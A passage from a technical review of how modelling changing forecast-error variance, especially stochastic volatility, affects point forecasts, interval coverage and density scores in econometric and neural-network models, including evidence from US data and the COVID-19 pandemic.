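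These figures assume that the forecaster knows the variances. Patilea and Raïssi prove that, in large samples, weights estimated by smoothing past squared residuals do as well as weights based on the true variances. Romano and Wolf quote an objection from Angrist and Pischke that in smaller samples, badly estimated weights can do more harm than good. They reply that even a wrong variance model can bring large gains when the variance clearly changes, and they suggest using weights only if a test first finds a changing variance. Chaudhuri and Renault instead choose weights to suit a particular target, such as a prediction. They show that the resulting estimate can be at least as precise as one from either standard method, even when the variance model is wrong.

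### Many coefficients, few data and extreme observations

Estimation error matters more when a model has many coefficients. If the predictors are unrelated to the variance, estimating k coefficients from n observations adds roughly 5k/n to the mean squared error without weights and 1.8k/n with them.

| Coefficients | Observations | RMSE, unweighted | RMSE, weighted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
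| 1 | 100 | 2.247 | 2.240 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 2.291 | 2.256 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 2.449 | 2.315 | 5.8% |

A VAR with 20 series and four lags has 81 coefficients in each equation, so weighting could matter a lot. But a Bayesian VAR shrinks most of the coefficients towards zero, which limits the estimation error and leaves less for the weights to improve.

The variance model also affects how strongly the prior shrinks the estimates. Suppose the prior for the mean in the example is centred on zero with a variance of 0.05. A constant-variance model weights the sample average and the prior equally. Using the correct variances raises the weight on the data to 74%, because the calm observations are more informative than the constant-variance model assumes.

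A single extreme observation can move the point forecast too. If 99 observations have a standard deviation of 1 and the hundredth has an error of 30, the unweighted average shifts by 0.3, three times its usual standard error. That shift alone raises the RMSE by about 4%. A model that assigns the hundredth observation a standard deviation of 20 gives it 1/400 of the usual weight, and the shift almost disappears. Chan describes this effect in Bayesian VARs, where extreme pandemic data badly distorted constant-variance forecasts.

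### When the centre depends on the variance

In a volatility-in-mean model, m contains σ_t, so a new variance estimate directly changes the point forecast. In the main model of Hiraki and colleagues, each series' own volatility affects its point forecast in this way. They also let volatility shift the common factors, but this did not improve the forecasts.

Transforming the data has a similar effect. Forecasters often model the logarithm of a series and convert the forecast back. If the logarithm is normal with mean m and variance σ², the original series has median exp(m) and, as in the earlier formula for the expected variance, a higher mean of

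exp(m + σ²/2)

With σ = 0.1 in calm periods and 0.3 in turbulent ones, the mean is 0.5% above the median in calm periods and 4.6% above it in turbulent ones. A constant-variance model would put the mean 2.5% above the median in both. Its forecasts would be about 2% too high in calm periods, raising the RMSE there by 2%, and about 2% too low in turbulent periods, raising the RMSE there by only 0.2%. Studies that score growth in log differences do not convert forecasts back from logs, so their RMSEs do not include this effect.

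The conversion can fail with stochastic volatility. If log-volatility is normal, the variance has such a long upper tail that the average of exp(σ²/2) is infinite, and so is the mean of the original series. A simulation will still produce a finite average, but that average depends on the few most extreme draws. The median is still exp(m), so it is the safer point forecast.

In an example from Gneiting, the point forecast depends entirely on the variance. The outcome is the square of a GARCH series with mean zero, so its mean is σ_t² and its median is 0.455σ_t². Over 100,000 simulated periods, forecasting σ_t² gave a mean squared error of 5.07, compared with 7.61 for a constant forecast of 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median, rather than the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. Forecasting the median reduced the error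 to 0.86.

### Skewed errors and unequal costs

Skewed errors also separate the mean from the median. If e has mean zero and median −0.2, the best forecast is still m under squared error, but m − 0.2σ_t under absolute error. The latter is 0.2 below the mean when σ_t is 1 and 0.6 below it when σ_t is 3.

The variance matters much more if errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the best forecast when each unit of under-forecasting costs a and each unit of over-forecasting costs b. With normal errors it is

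m + σ_t Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b))

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a shop loses nine times as much on each item it runs out of as on each item left over. It should stock the 90th percentile of demand, m + 1.28σ_t. In the two-variance example, that is 1.28 above the mean in calm periods and 3.84 above it in turbulent ones, whereas a constant-variance model would always add 2.87. The shop's expected cost would then be about 20% higher than with the correct variances, even though both models have the same m.

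The ends of a prediction interval are quantiles too, which is why they respond to the variance in the same way.

Christoffersen and Diebold also study a loss that grows roughly exponentially on one side and linearly on the other. The best forecast is then m + aσ_t²/2, where a now measures the asymmetry. In a very calm period, a fixed adjustment based on the average variance can do worse than no adjustment, because it moves the forecast too far from the mean.

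### Neural networks trained on the mean and variance together

A neural network can output both a mean m(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input x. The usual training method, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, adjusts the network to minimise the negative log score. Apart from a constant, each data point contributes

½ log σ²(x) + (y − m(x))²/(2σ²(x))

The gradient with respect to the mean is (m(x) − y)/σ²(x), which weights each point by 1/σ²(x), as in weighted least squares. In a correctly specified regression, a high variance means noisy data, so a low weight is appropriate. But early in training, a network's errors may be large because it has not yet learned the pattern. If it responds by raising the variance for those points, their weight falls and it learns them even more slowly.

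Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training a network to predict the mean and variance together can leave the mean poorly fitted. They trained a network this way on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After ten million updates it still had not fitted part of the curve, whereas the same network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000. In the part that joint training missed, weighting errors by the inverse of the predicted variance had the same effect as cutting the chance of sampling a point from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

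Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by σ^{2β}, treating that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β to 0 gives the original method, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommended 0.5 as a compromise between point accuracy and log score. Training on squared error alone had the best RMSE, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on all 12 standard regression datasets tested. The original joint method did so on five, the β = 0.5 version on seven and the β = 1 version on nine.

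Even with β = 1, the variance can affect the mean through network layers that both outputs share. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, prevented this by stopping the variance's gradient from changing the shared layers. Combined with the squared-error gradient for the mean, this guarantees the same mean forecasts as a network trained without a variance output, given the same starting values and random numbers. However, the shared layers may then discard information that predicts the variance but not the mean.

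More recent evidence suggests that joint training need not harm the mean. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on molecular, image and tabular data. They stopped training when the mean forecasts were most accurate on held-out data, then used the same data to correct the scale of the variances. Most methods had similar MAEs. On a housing dataset, ordinary joint training reduced the MAE from 0.308 to 0.291. Jordahn and colleagues suspect some earlier failures arose because researchers stopped training at the best log score, before the mean had finished improving. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) also found that joint training could beat squared error, although a reformulation meant to stabilize it could reduce accuracy on data without noise.

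Jordahn and colleagues' method trains the mean first, freezes it, and then fits the variance to held-out data, so fitting the variance cannot change the point forecasts. In a test of estimating people's ages from photographs, the mean absolute error was 4.88 years with either a constant or a changing variance, but the changing variance improved the average log score per photograph by 0.18.

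## How much has it improved intervals for economic series?

If the variance affects point forecasts only indirectly, adding stochastic volatility (SV) to an economic forecasting model should change its interval coverage a lot and its RMSE only a little. Clark tested this on US data, using only the figures a forecaster would have had at the time.

### US forecasts from 1985 to 2008

In every quarter from the start of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, Clark forecast GDP growth, the unemployment rate, inflation and the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate. Each time, Clark refitted the models to the data as published at that date and calculated 70% intervals.

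One comparison used a separate autoregression for each variable, with and without SV. Another used BVARs with and without SV, fitted to the latest 20 years of data. Both BVARs had a prior that pulls the variables towards plausible long-run values, such as 3% for GDP growth. The table gives the results for forecasts one quarter ahead. The RMSE ratio is the RMSE with SV divided by the RMSE without it, so values below 1 favour SV.

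| Variable | Autoregression: coverage, constant → SV | RMSE ratio | BVAR: coverage, constant → SV | RMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 94.7% → 71.6% | 1.02 | 85.3% → 70.5% | 0.97 |
| Unemployment | 88.4% → 68.4% | 1.00 | 84.2% → 72.6% | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 86.3% → 65.3% | 1.00 | 73.7% → 71.6% | 0.99 |
| Federal funds rate | 94.7% → 72.6% | 0.90 | 90.5% → 78.9% | 0.87 |

With 95 forecasts, the coverage of a correct 70% interval has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. Coverage is within about one standard error of 70% for all the autoregressions with SV, but three to five standard errors too high for those with constant variance. Among the BVARs with SV, only the intervals for the funds rate are still clearly too wide.

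The inflation autoregression isolates the effect of the variance. Clark fixed its coefficients in advance, so its forecast for the next quarter is average inflation over the last four quarters. SV could not change this forecast, and the RMSE stayed the same apart from simulation noise. But coverage of the 70% intervals fell from 86% to 65%.

SV improved the point forecasts of the BVARs. The gains were larger when Clark fitted the models to all the data since 1961, with RMSE ratios of 0.93 for GDP growth, 0.94 for unemployment, 0.98 for inflation and 0.84 for the funds rate. The weighting effect described earlier is a likely explanation, since each equation has 20 coefficients on past values and the longer sample always includes the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s. Clark reports that D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone also found that SV improved point forecasts, in a BVAR whose coefficients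 also changed over time.

Clark also scored the joint predictive distribution of the four variables, using a version of the log score in which lower is better. One quarter ahead, the constant-variance autoregressions scored 9.23. Switching to the constant-variance BVAR, which lets the variables predict one another, improved the score to 8.53, but adding SV to the autoregressions improved it more, to 7.60. The BVAR with SV scored 7.35.

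The benefit of SV shrank at longer horizons. In the BVARs, SV improved the score by 1.18 one quarter ahead and 0.80 two quarters ahead. The improvements at one year (0.35) and two years (0.64) were not statistically significant. In the autoregressions, there was no gain at two years. Clark calculated these scores as if every predictive distribution were normal, so they leave out any benefit from SV's fat tails.

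Clark also measures how far off the widths were by converting each PIT into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, so that a PIT of 0.95 becomes 1.645. If the forecasts are right, these normalised errors have a variance of 1 and are independent over time. For GDP growth, their variance was 0.27 in the constant-variance autoregression, so the forecast standard deviation was nearly twice as large as it should have been. SV raised the variance to 0.83, but it did much less to reduce dependence over time. In the BVARs, the correlation between one quarter's normalised error for the funds rate and the next was about 0.55 without SV and 0.48 with it. Errors fall on the same side for several quarters mainly because the centre of the forecast is off, and SV hardly changes the centre.

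### Right coverage from a biased forecast

For the funds rate, a constant-variance BVAR without the prior on long-run values also produced a bad interval that looked good. One quarter ahead, the model's 70% intervals contained 92.6% of outcomes, so they were far too wide. Two years ahead, they contained 70.5%, which looks almost perfect.

The intervals were probably still too wide, and they were also centered too high. The model forecast that the funds rate would return to too high a level, and its average forecast exceeded the actual rate by 0.16 percentage points at one quarter and 1.25 points at two years. About 15% of outcomes should have fallen on each side of the interval, but 27.3% fell below it and only 2.2% above it.

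When SV narrows an interval, errors in the interval's centre may leave more outcomes outside it. When Clark fitted the BVARs to all the data since 1961, constant-variance intervals for the funds rate one year ahead contained 83% of outcomes, while those with SV contained 58%. Both coverage rates are about equally far from the nominal rate, but SV reduced the RMSE by 8%.

### Structural models

Many central banks also use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the path of the economy from the decisions of households, firms and policymakers. Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016), in *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, tested whether SV helps these models too. In a small DSGE model, they let the volatility of shocks to technology, government spending and monetary policy change over time. They forecast US output growth, inflation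 and the federal funds rate for each quarter from the end of 1991 to the start of 2011.

They also included a much simpler alternative, in which the variances changed once, at the end of 1984. The table compares 70% intervals one quarter ahead. SV is the version in which log-volatility follows a random walk. The last three columns compare SV with constant variance.

| Variable | Coverage: constant | Coverage: one break | Coverage: SV | Change in average width | RMSE ratio | Gain in log score |
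|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 89% | 76% | 76% | −31% | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Inflation | 87% | 74% | 76% | −22% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Federal funds rate | 86% | 62% | 73% | −40% | 0.91 | 0.37 |

For output growth and inflation, the RMSE hardly changed, but the 70% intervals became 22–31% narrower and their coverage moved most of the way to 70%. Coverage of the 90% intervals started closer to its target and fell from 96% for all three variables to between 91% and 94%.

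At longer horizons, SV improved the point forecasts but worsened the density forecasts. Two years ahead, it reduced the RMSE by 14% for inflation and 11% for the funds rate, but the joint log score for the three variables fell from −7.06 to −12.87 (higher is better). The version of SV with a long-run level did slightly better, at −11.46. Much of the loss came from the funds rate. With constant variance, its 70% intervals were already too narrow, containing only 54% of outcomes. SV narrowed them further, and coverage fell to 49%. The log score heavily penalises outcomes that fall outside narrow intervals, which is probably why it fell so much more than coverage did.

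### Keeping the point forecast fixed

Adding SV to a VAR or a DSGE model changes the centre of the forecast as well as its width, so the gain in the density score mixes two effects. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017) separated them in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors* by using the average forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters as point forecasts and modelling only the size of the errors. Every method they compared therefore had the same RMSE.

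Since the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated, Clark and colleagues split each error into parts that should not be. For a forecast made two quarters ahead,

error = (revision after one quarter) + (revision after two quarters) + (error of the final forecast)

The final forecast is the one the survey publishes during the quarter being forecast, before the outcome is known. If forecasters use all the information they have, their revisions are unpredictable, so the revisions and the final error are uncorrelated with one another. Clark and colleagues fitted an SV model to the revisions and final errors, simulated future values and added them up to get an interval at each horizon.

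They compared these intervals with ones that used the average error variance over the previous 60 quarters, a method similar to those of several central banks. For GDP growth from 1984 to early 2016, the 70% intervals contained 68% to 74% of outcomes with SV and 77% to 81% with the 60-quarter average, depending on the horizon. SV improved the CRPS by about 10% for GDP growth, inflation in the GDP price index and the Treasury bill rate, and by less for unemployment.

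The results for inflation were less favourable. For the GDP price index, both methods produced intervals that were too wide, and SV improved coverage only at shorter horizons. For consumer prices, which Clark and colleagues could test only from late 1996, SV made the CRPS worse. They suggest the short sample and large swings in inflation around the 2007–2009 recession may be responsible.

Clark and colleagues cite Clark and Ravazzolo (2015), who found that VARs with SV forecast more accurately than VARs with GARCH. They also report that several attempts to combine SV with fat-tailed errors, including one by Chiu, Mumtaz and Pinter, had "varying" success.

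An even simpler method may work nearly as well as a volatility model. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2025) builds intervals for growth and inflation around the point forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). To get an 80% interval, it adds and subtracts the 80th percentile of the IMF's recent absolute errors at the same horizon. If the interval for a longer horizon is narrower than the one for a shorter horizon, it averages the two.

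This method handles extreme observations well. Suppose nine of the last ten errors were 1 percentage point and the tenth was 10 points. The root mean squared error is 3.3 points, so an interval based on a normal distribution would be ±4.2 points, whereas the method of Becker and colleagues gives ±1 point. They chose it partly because of the extreme data from the pandemic. However, it assumes that positive and negative errors are equally likely, and its intervals adjust slowly when the typical error changes.

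Becker and colleagues found that coverage was close to the stated level and interval scores were similar to or better than those of more complex time-series models. Some of this may be due to the IMF's point forecasts, which can reflect policy announcements and other news missing from a time-series model. Even so, these intervals are a harder benchmark for SV to beat than a constant variance fitted to decades of data. A forecaster who already has good point forecasts and a record of their errors can get reasonable intervals with little extra work.

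### Misses that come in runs

SV has been less successful at preventing misses from clustering. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues forecast US GDP growth, inflation, the funds rate and a credit spread (the gap between corporate and government bond yields) from 1980 to mid-2013. They used VARs whose coefficients and variances change over time. In the standard version, each coefficient and variance follows its own random walk, while in two others a few common factors drive most of the changes. All the models include SV, so the study can show which problems remain with SV but not what SV adds.

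The table gives the coverage of 68% intervals from the standard version.

| Variable | Two lags, one quarter ahead | Two lags, two years ahead | Five lags, one quarter ahead | Five lags, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 68% | 82% | 78% | 99% |
| Inflation | 78% | 83% | 82% | 98% |
| Federal funds rate | 69% | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Credit spread | 67% | 69% | 72% | 92% |

One quarter ahead, the model with two lags had nearly perfect coverage for every variable except inflation. With five lags, the two-year intervals for GDP growth contained almost every outcome and were more than three times as wide as with two lags. A likely reason is that the larger model has 84 drifting coefficients instead of 36, and uncertainty about their future values widens the intervals no matter how well the model estimates the volatility of the shocks.

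Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues also applied Christoffersen's tests and concluded that forecasts of output growth and interest rates rarely combine correct coverage with independent misses. Their evidence is stronger for interest rates. One quarter ahead, three of the six models failed the independence test for the funds rate, with test statistics as high as 13.3 against a threshold of 3.84, while none failed it for GDP growth.

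The failures for GDP growth one quarter ahead come from the coverage test, whose results do not match the coverage rates. The test rejects the standard two-lag model, whose intervals contained exactly 68% of outcomes, but accepts intervals for inflation that contained 83%. The test statistics are generally lowest where coverage is about 83%, which suggests that the tests used the wrong target. For forecasts two years ahead, the independence statistics for the funds rate and the credit spread exceed 40 in the two-lag models. But these forecasts overlap, so even ideal intervals would produce runs of misses.

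Diebold and colleagues found similar clustering for the funds rate in their DSGE model. The 70% intervals from all versions failed the independence test, and the statistic was larger with SV (13.6) than with constant variance (4.1). The researchers attribute this to the centre of the forecast, because small DSGE models underestimate how long movements in the economy last. If the centre stays too high for several quarters, a wide interval may still contain the outcomes, while a narrower one misses several in a row. The 90% intervals with SV passed the test, but they missed only about five times in 78 quarters, too few to show much about clustering.

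### How much of the gain depends on the Great Moderation?

In the studies by Clark and by Diebold and colleagues, every constant-variance interval was too wide one quarter ahead. This is to be expected, since the tests mostly cover years after the large fall in volatility in the mid-1980s. SV could help much less in a test period with no such fall.

Clark's intervals suggest that much of the benefit came early in the test. Until the late 1990s, the SV intervals were usually much narrower than the constant-variance intervals. In roughly the last decade of the test, they were fairly similar to those from constant-variance models fitted to the latest 20 years of data, because the volatile years had dropped out of that sample. Intervals from constant-variance models fitted to all the data since 1961 stayed considerably wider.

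The model with a single break in 1984 supports the same conclusion. For output growth and inflation, its coverage was about as good as SV's, so most of the improvement in coverage came from recognising one fall in volatility. Diebold and colleagues knew when that fall had happened, but a forecaster in 1992 would have had to recognise it and decide that it would last.

The single-break model did much worse than SV on the joint log score, even before the 2007–2009 recession. For forecasts one quarter ahead up to the end of 2007, it scored −6.14, compared with −5.91 for constant variance and −5.61 for SV. SV therefore did more than correct for the 1984 change in variance.

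Diebold and colleagues also show how the results change when the test includes the recession. The table gives the gain in log score from replacing constant variance with random-walk SV.

| Horizon | Output growth, to 2007 | Output growth, to early 2011 | Inflation, to 2007 | Inflation, to early 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 2 quarters | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
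| 4 quarters | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 8 quarters | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Adding 13 quarters halved SV's gain for output growth one quarter ahead and turned its gains one and two years ahead into losses. The averages imply that SV did worse than constant variance by about 0.5 per quarter in those 13 quarters. Part of this came from the last quarter of 2008, when output fell sharply and unexpectedly. The constant-variance model's intervals were still wide because of data from before 1984, so it gave the fall a higher probability. This was more luck than skill, since those intervals had been too wide for two decades. SV raised its estimate of volatility only after the large errors had occurred. The gains for inflation mostly remained.

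The survey forecasts provide some evidence that SV can help without a large fall in volatility. Clark and colleagues repeated their comparison using averages over the previous 20, 40 and 80 quarters and reached broadly the same conclusions. By 1989, a 20-quarter average no longer includes the years before 1984, yet SV still did better over the whole period to 2016. However, a standard deviation estimated from 20 errors is accurate only to within about 16%, so some of SV's advantage may come from using more data. The results for consumer prices also suggest that the benefit may depend on falling volatility. The 60-quarter intervals for growth, unemployment and the GDP price index narrowed over the first half of the test, while those for consumer prices tended to widen over time, and consumer prices were the only series for which SV made the CRPS worse.

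Chan's comparison of large VARs also favoured SV over constant variance, but it covers the period from 1975, which includes turbulent years before the Great Moderation. Chan reports totals for the whole period, which don't show how much of the gain came from the years after 1984.

The gain also depends on whether the standard deviation rises or falls and on the score used. The next table assumes normal errors and shows the losses of a forecaster who has not noticed the change, relative to one who knows the new standard deviation.

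| Unnoticed change in the standard deviation | Coverage of 70% intervals | Increase in CRPS | Loss in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 96% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Falls by one-sixth | 79% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Doubles | 40% | 8% | 0.81 |

Intervals that are 20% too wide, as in the second row, have clearly wrong coverage but almost the same CRPS. A 10% improvement in CRPS, like the one for GDP growth in the survey forecasts, therefore requires periods when the constant variance was badly wrong. Tests that begin in the mid-1980s mainly measure how much missing a fall in volatility worsens the forecasts. Missing a rise of the same proportion worsens the log score two and a half times as much, so these tests could understate the value of a model that adapts to a rise in time. In 2008, SV widened its intervals too late for the first large errors.

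## How did these models cope with the COVID-19 pandemic?

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly fall (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*). Government transfers raised real personal income by about 12% in the same month, three times more than its previous record. Forecasters had to decide how much these few months should affect a model's coefficients and how long they should widen its forecast intervals.

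### How constant variance distorted the central forecast

Carriero and colleagues fitted BVARs with 12 lags to 16 monthly US series starting in 1959. With data up to April 2020, the constant-variance model's median forecast for payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate. (The rate is 12 times the monthly change in logs, so it can fall below −100%.) The same model with random-walk SV gave −17.8%, and a version with extra terms for outliers gave −20.1%. Employment rose in May, so all three forecasts had the wrong sign, but the constant-variance forecast missed by over 100 points more than the other two. The constant-variance model's 68% interval for a year ahead was at least 100 points wide.

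How a model treats variance usually has little effect on its point forecasts. The effect was very large here because the constant-variance model gave April 2020 full weight when estimating its coefficients, while the stochastic volatility model gave it very little.

Protecting the coefficients does not fully protect the forecast, because the forecast also depends on the latest data. In an autoregression with φ = 0.5, a 15% fall in April implies a further fall of about 7.5% in May, even if φ is exactly right.

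Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, used a constant-variance VAR with eight monthly and three quarterly US series from 1964 onwards. When they included every month up to May 2020 in the estimation, the median forecast put GDP more than 40% below its pre-pandemic level by the end of the year. Ending the estimation sample in January 2020 reduced the predicted shortfall to about 20%. That was still far too pessimistic, since GDP regained its pre-pandemic level in 2021. The model's coefficients reflected the persistence of shocks in earlier recessions, so it forecast that the effects of the April collapse would also last.

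### Why ordinary SV kept the intervals too wide

In the calm series from earlier, log-volatility follows a random walk and is uncertain, with a variance of 0.2. If an error is 70 times the usual size, a model with normal errors raises the most probable standard deviation about tenfold, and the median forecast of volatility stays at that level. With Student t errors (ν = 5), the most probable standard deviation rises by only 28%.

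In the ordinary SV model for payrolls, the standard deviation of the errors rose from below 10 points to nearly 60 in April 2020, and was still about 20 in estimates made with data up to September. At each date, the model projected the current standard deviation forward. In March, April and June, its intervals were usually wider than even those from the constant-variance model.

### Rescaling a few known months

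Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, used the fact that everyone knew when the shock had started. They multiplied all the errors in a constant-variance VAR by a common factor:

y_t = (constant and past values) + s_t ε_t, where ε_t ~ N(0, Σ)

The factor s_t is 1 before March 2020 and takes separate values s̄₀, s̄₁ and s̄₂ in March, April and May. After that it decays towards 1, so that j months after May it equals

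1 + (s̄₂ − 1)ρ^j

Once s_t is known, dividing the data by it leaves an ordinary VAR, so the method needs little extra computation. Lenza and Primiceri fitted the model to monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The estimates of the three factors peaked near 17, 70 and 20. April, with a factor near 70, therefore received about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month, and the estimated responses to shocks were very similar to those from data ending in February.

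They argued that standard volatility models would handle such a jump poorly, because those models estimate from past data how far volatility can move. If τ is 0.2, a 70-fold rise in the standard deviation is a shock to log-volatility of more than 40 standard deviations.

The decay rate determines how long the intervals stay wide, and in May 2020 there were no data to estimate it. Lenza and Primiceri centred their prior on ρ = 0.8. The table shows what different values of ρ imply if s̄₂ is 20.

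| ρ | Standard deviation in June 2020, relative to normal | December 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 6.4 |

When Schorfheide and Song later added this rescaling to their own VAR, the point forecasts were similar to those from dropping the extreme months. But the estimated decay was slow, and the intervals were unreasonably wide.

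### Letting the model find the outliers

Carriero and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need to know the date. They gave each shock a persistent volatility and two temporary scales:

u_jt = exp(h_jt/2) × o_jt × q_jt × z_jt

Here z_jt is standard normal and h_jt follows a random walk. The outlier state o_jt is usually 1, but with probability p_j it takes a value between 2 and 20 for one month. The second scale, q_jt, varies every month and gives the errors Student t tails. The version they recommend includes both o_jt and q_jt, while another includes only o_jt.

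In the recommended version, the total standard deviation of payroll errors jumped to about 90 in April 2020, higher than under ordinary SV. But the persistent part, on which forecasts for later months mainly depend, peaked at only about 12. The intervals were therefore much narrower than those from ordinary SV, although the point forecasts were similar for most variables.

The model treats outlier states as independent from month to month, which fits the pandemic poorly. When Carriero and colleagues tried a single outlier state for all the series, it identified March to June 2020 as outliers and almost no earlier months. If outliers occur independently once every four years on average, the probability of four in a row is about one in five million. The model may therefore understate the chance of a second extreme month just after the first. Carriero and colleagues considered letting outliers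 persist, but thought it would be hard to distinguish persistent outliers from ordinary changes in volatility in a short sample.

They compared the models by total one-month log score. The table gives the difference from ordinary SV, with positive numbers better.

| Forecasts made in | Outlier state | Outlier state and Student t | Outliers treated as missing | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
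| 1975–1984 | 33 | 8 | 17 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 30 | 22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 – February 2021 | 233 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 – February 2021 only | −1 | 3 | −66 | −618 |

Almost all of the outlier models' advantage during the pandemic came from four months. From July 2020, they did about as well as ordinary SV on this measure, even though ordinary SV had produced much wider intervals in the spring.

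A longer, pre-pandemic test used forecasts from 1975 to 2017. The recommended model's RMSE was mostly within 2% of ordinary SV's. Its CRPS was also nearly the same one month ahead, but two years ahead it was 9% better for payroll employment and 15% better for real income, the series with the most outliers. This is probably because, without an outlier term, brief spikes raise the estimate of τ, which widens long-range intervals most.

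### Leaving the extreme months out

Forecasters can also drop the extreme months. Schorfheide and Song published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using coefficients estimated on data up to January 2020. The first forecasts were poor. In April, the median forecast for second-quarter GDP growth was −2.8%, but actual growth was −9.4%. The forecast for unemployment was 5.2%, but the actual rate was 13.1%. The monthly data did not yet show how severe the downturn was, but participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters could use other information.

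From July onwards, the forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. Schorfheide and Song concluded that forecasters should leave out data from March to June 2020 but include later months. They judged the forecasts from charts, because seventeen forecast dates were too few for meaningful average scores, so the evidence on coverage is thin. Unemployment fell below the 90% interval forecast in July, and consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was above the one forecast in December. Both the survey and the forecasts made in late 2020 missed the rise in inflation in 2021.

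Lenza and Primiceri accepted dropping the pandemic data when estimating coefficients but not when forecasting. In 2020 they wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". They based the original judgement on how plausible the intervals looked in mid-2020, when there were no later outcomes to compare them with.

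Carriero and colleagues' results offer a partial test. One of their models uses ordinary SV but treats any observation more than five interquartile ranges from the series' median as missing. It replaces outliers both in the starting data and in estimation, and its intervals were mostly narrow. But it makes no allowance for new outliers, and its log score in the pandemic was 740 points below ordinary SV's (the paper's text puts the gap at about 950). Even after June 2020, it lost about eight points a month.

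Danilo Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* adds a separate dummy variable for each pandemic month, with a prior that controls how much of the month's movement the dummy absorbs. If the dummies absorb everything, the method is equivalent to dropping the months. In the paper's application, the best prior discounted most of the information in those months but kept some.

### Evaluations with data up to 2023 and 2025

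Shang and Woźniak forecast ten US series one month ahead from January 2016, using data up to September 2025. Their benchmark has variance regimes with fixed dates, including one for the six months from March 2020. Nobody could have specified that regime in advance. The table compares other models with this benchmark.

| Model | Average gain in log score | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| SV | 0.76 | 1.2% |
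| Up to 20 regimes, shared by all shocks | 1.60 | 1.4% |
| Up to 20 regimes, separate for each shock | 0.18 | 1.7% |
| Two regimes, separate for each shock | −4.78 | 2.2% |

The last model has the best point forecasts in the table and by far the worst density forecasts. Shang and Woźniak trace its poor log score to three months: March 2020, April 2020 and March 2021. Without them, it does about as well as the other Markov-switching models. The test has about 116 forecasts, so those months must have lowered its score by roughly 190 points each compared with the 20-regime version. The model has two variance levels per shock, and probably neither was high enough for the pandemic. The three months don't explain why the model with 20 separate regimes beat SV on RMSE but not on the log score.

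The rise in inflation after the pandemic raised a different problem, because the forecast errors were mostly in one direction. Ferreira and colleagues let both the volatility and the skewness of shocks change over time. They forecast US output, prices and a credit spread from 1975 onwards, with outcomes up to the end of 2023. Their estimate of the skewness of inflation shocks rose after the pandemic, meaning that large upward surprises had become more likely than large downward ones. Their model's tail-weighted CRPS for the price level was 8–18% lower than that of an SV model without skewness, and its RMSE was 2–4% lower.

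These averages cover almost five decades, so they don't show how much of the gain came from 2021–2023. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that standard SV models tend to overstate uncertainty. They did not include a constant-variance model, so their results can't show whether SV itself helped during those years.

### Should intervals allow for another such shock?

One can reasonably argue for treating the pandemic as a one-off, because its cause and starting date are known and pre-pandemic relationships soon became useful again, as Schorfheide and Song's later forecasts suggest. Allowing for outliers also worsens forecasts in quiet times. From 1985 to 2007, both outlier models had lower log scores than ordinary SV.

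However, forecasters can identify a one-off shock only after it has happened. Removing spring 2020 from the sample corrects the coefficient estimates but doesn't make the model any better at handling the next extreme month. Smaller outliers also occurred before the pandemic. Industrial production jumped in December 1959 after a steel strike ended, and real income has had outliers throughout the post-war period. The simpler outlier model outperformed ordinary SV in 1975–1984 and 2008–2014 as well as in the pandemic.

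The probability and size of another extreme shock are much harder to estimate. Chan notes that the original, pre-pandemic version of the outlier state allowed scales of up to 10, and that Carriero and colleagues raised the limit to 20 because of the pandemic data. For the simpler model, they set a prior of one outlier every four years. After the model was fitted to the data, the estimated monthly probability of an outlier was 3.2% for real income and between about 0.3% and 1.1% for the other series.

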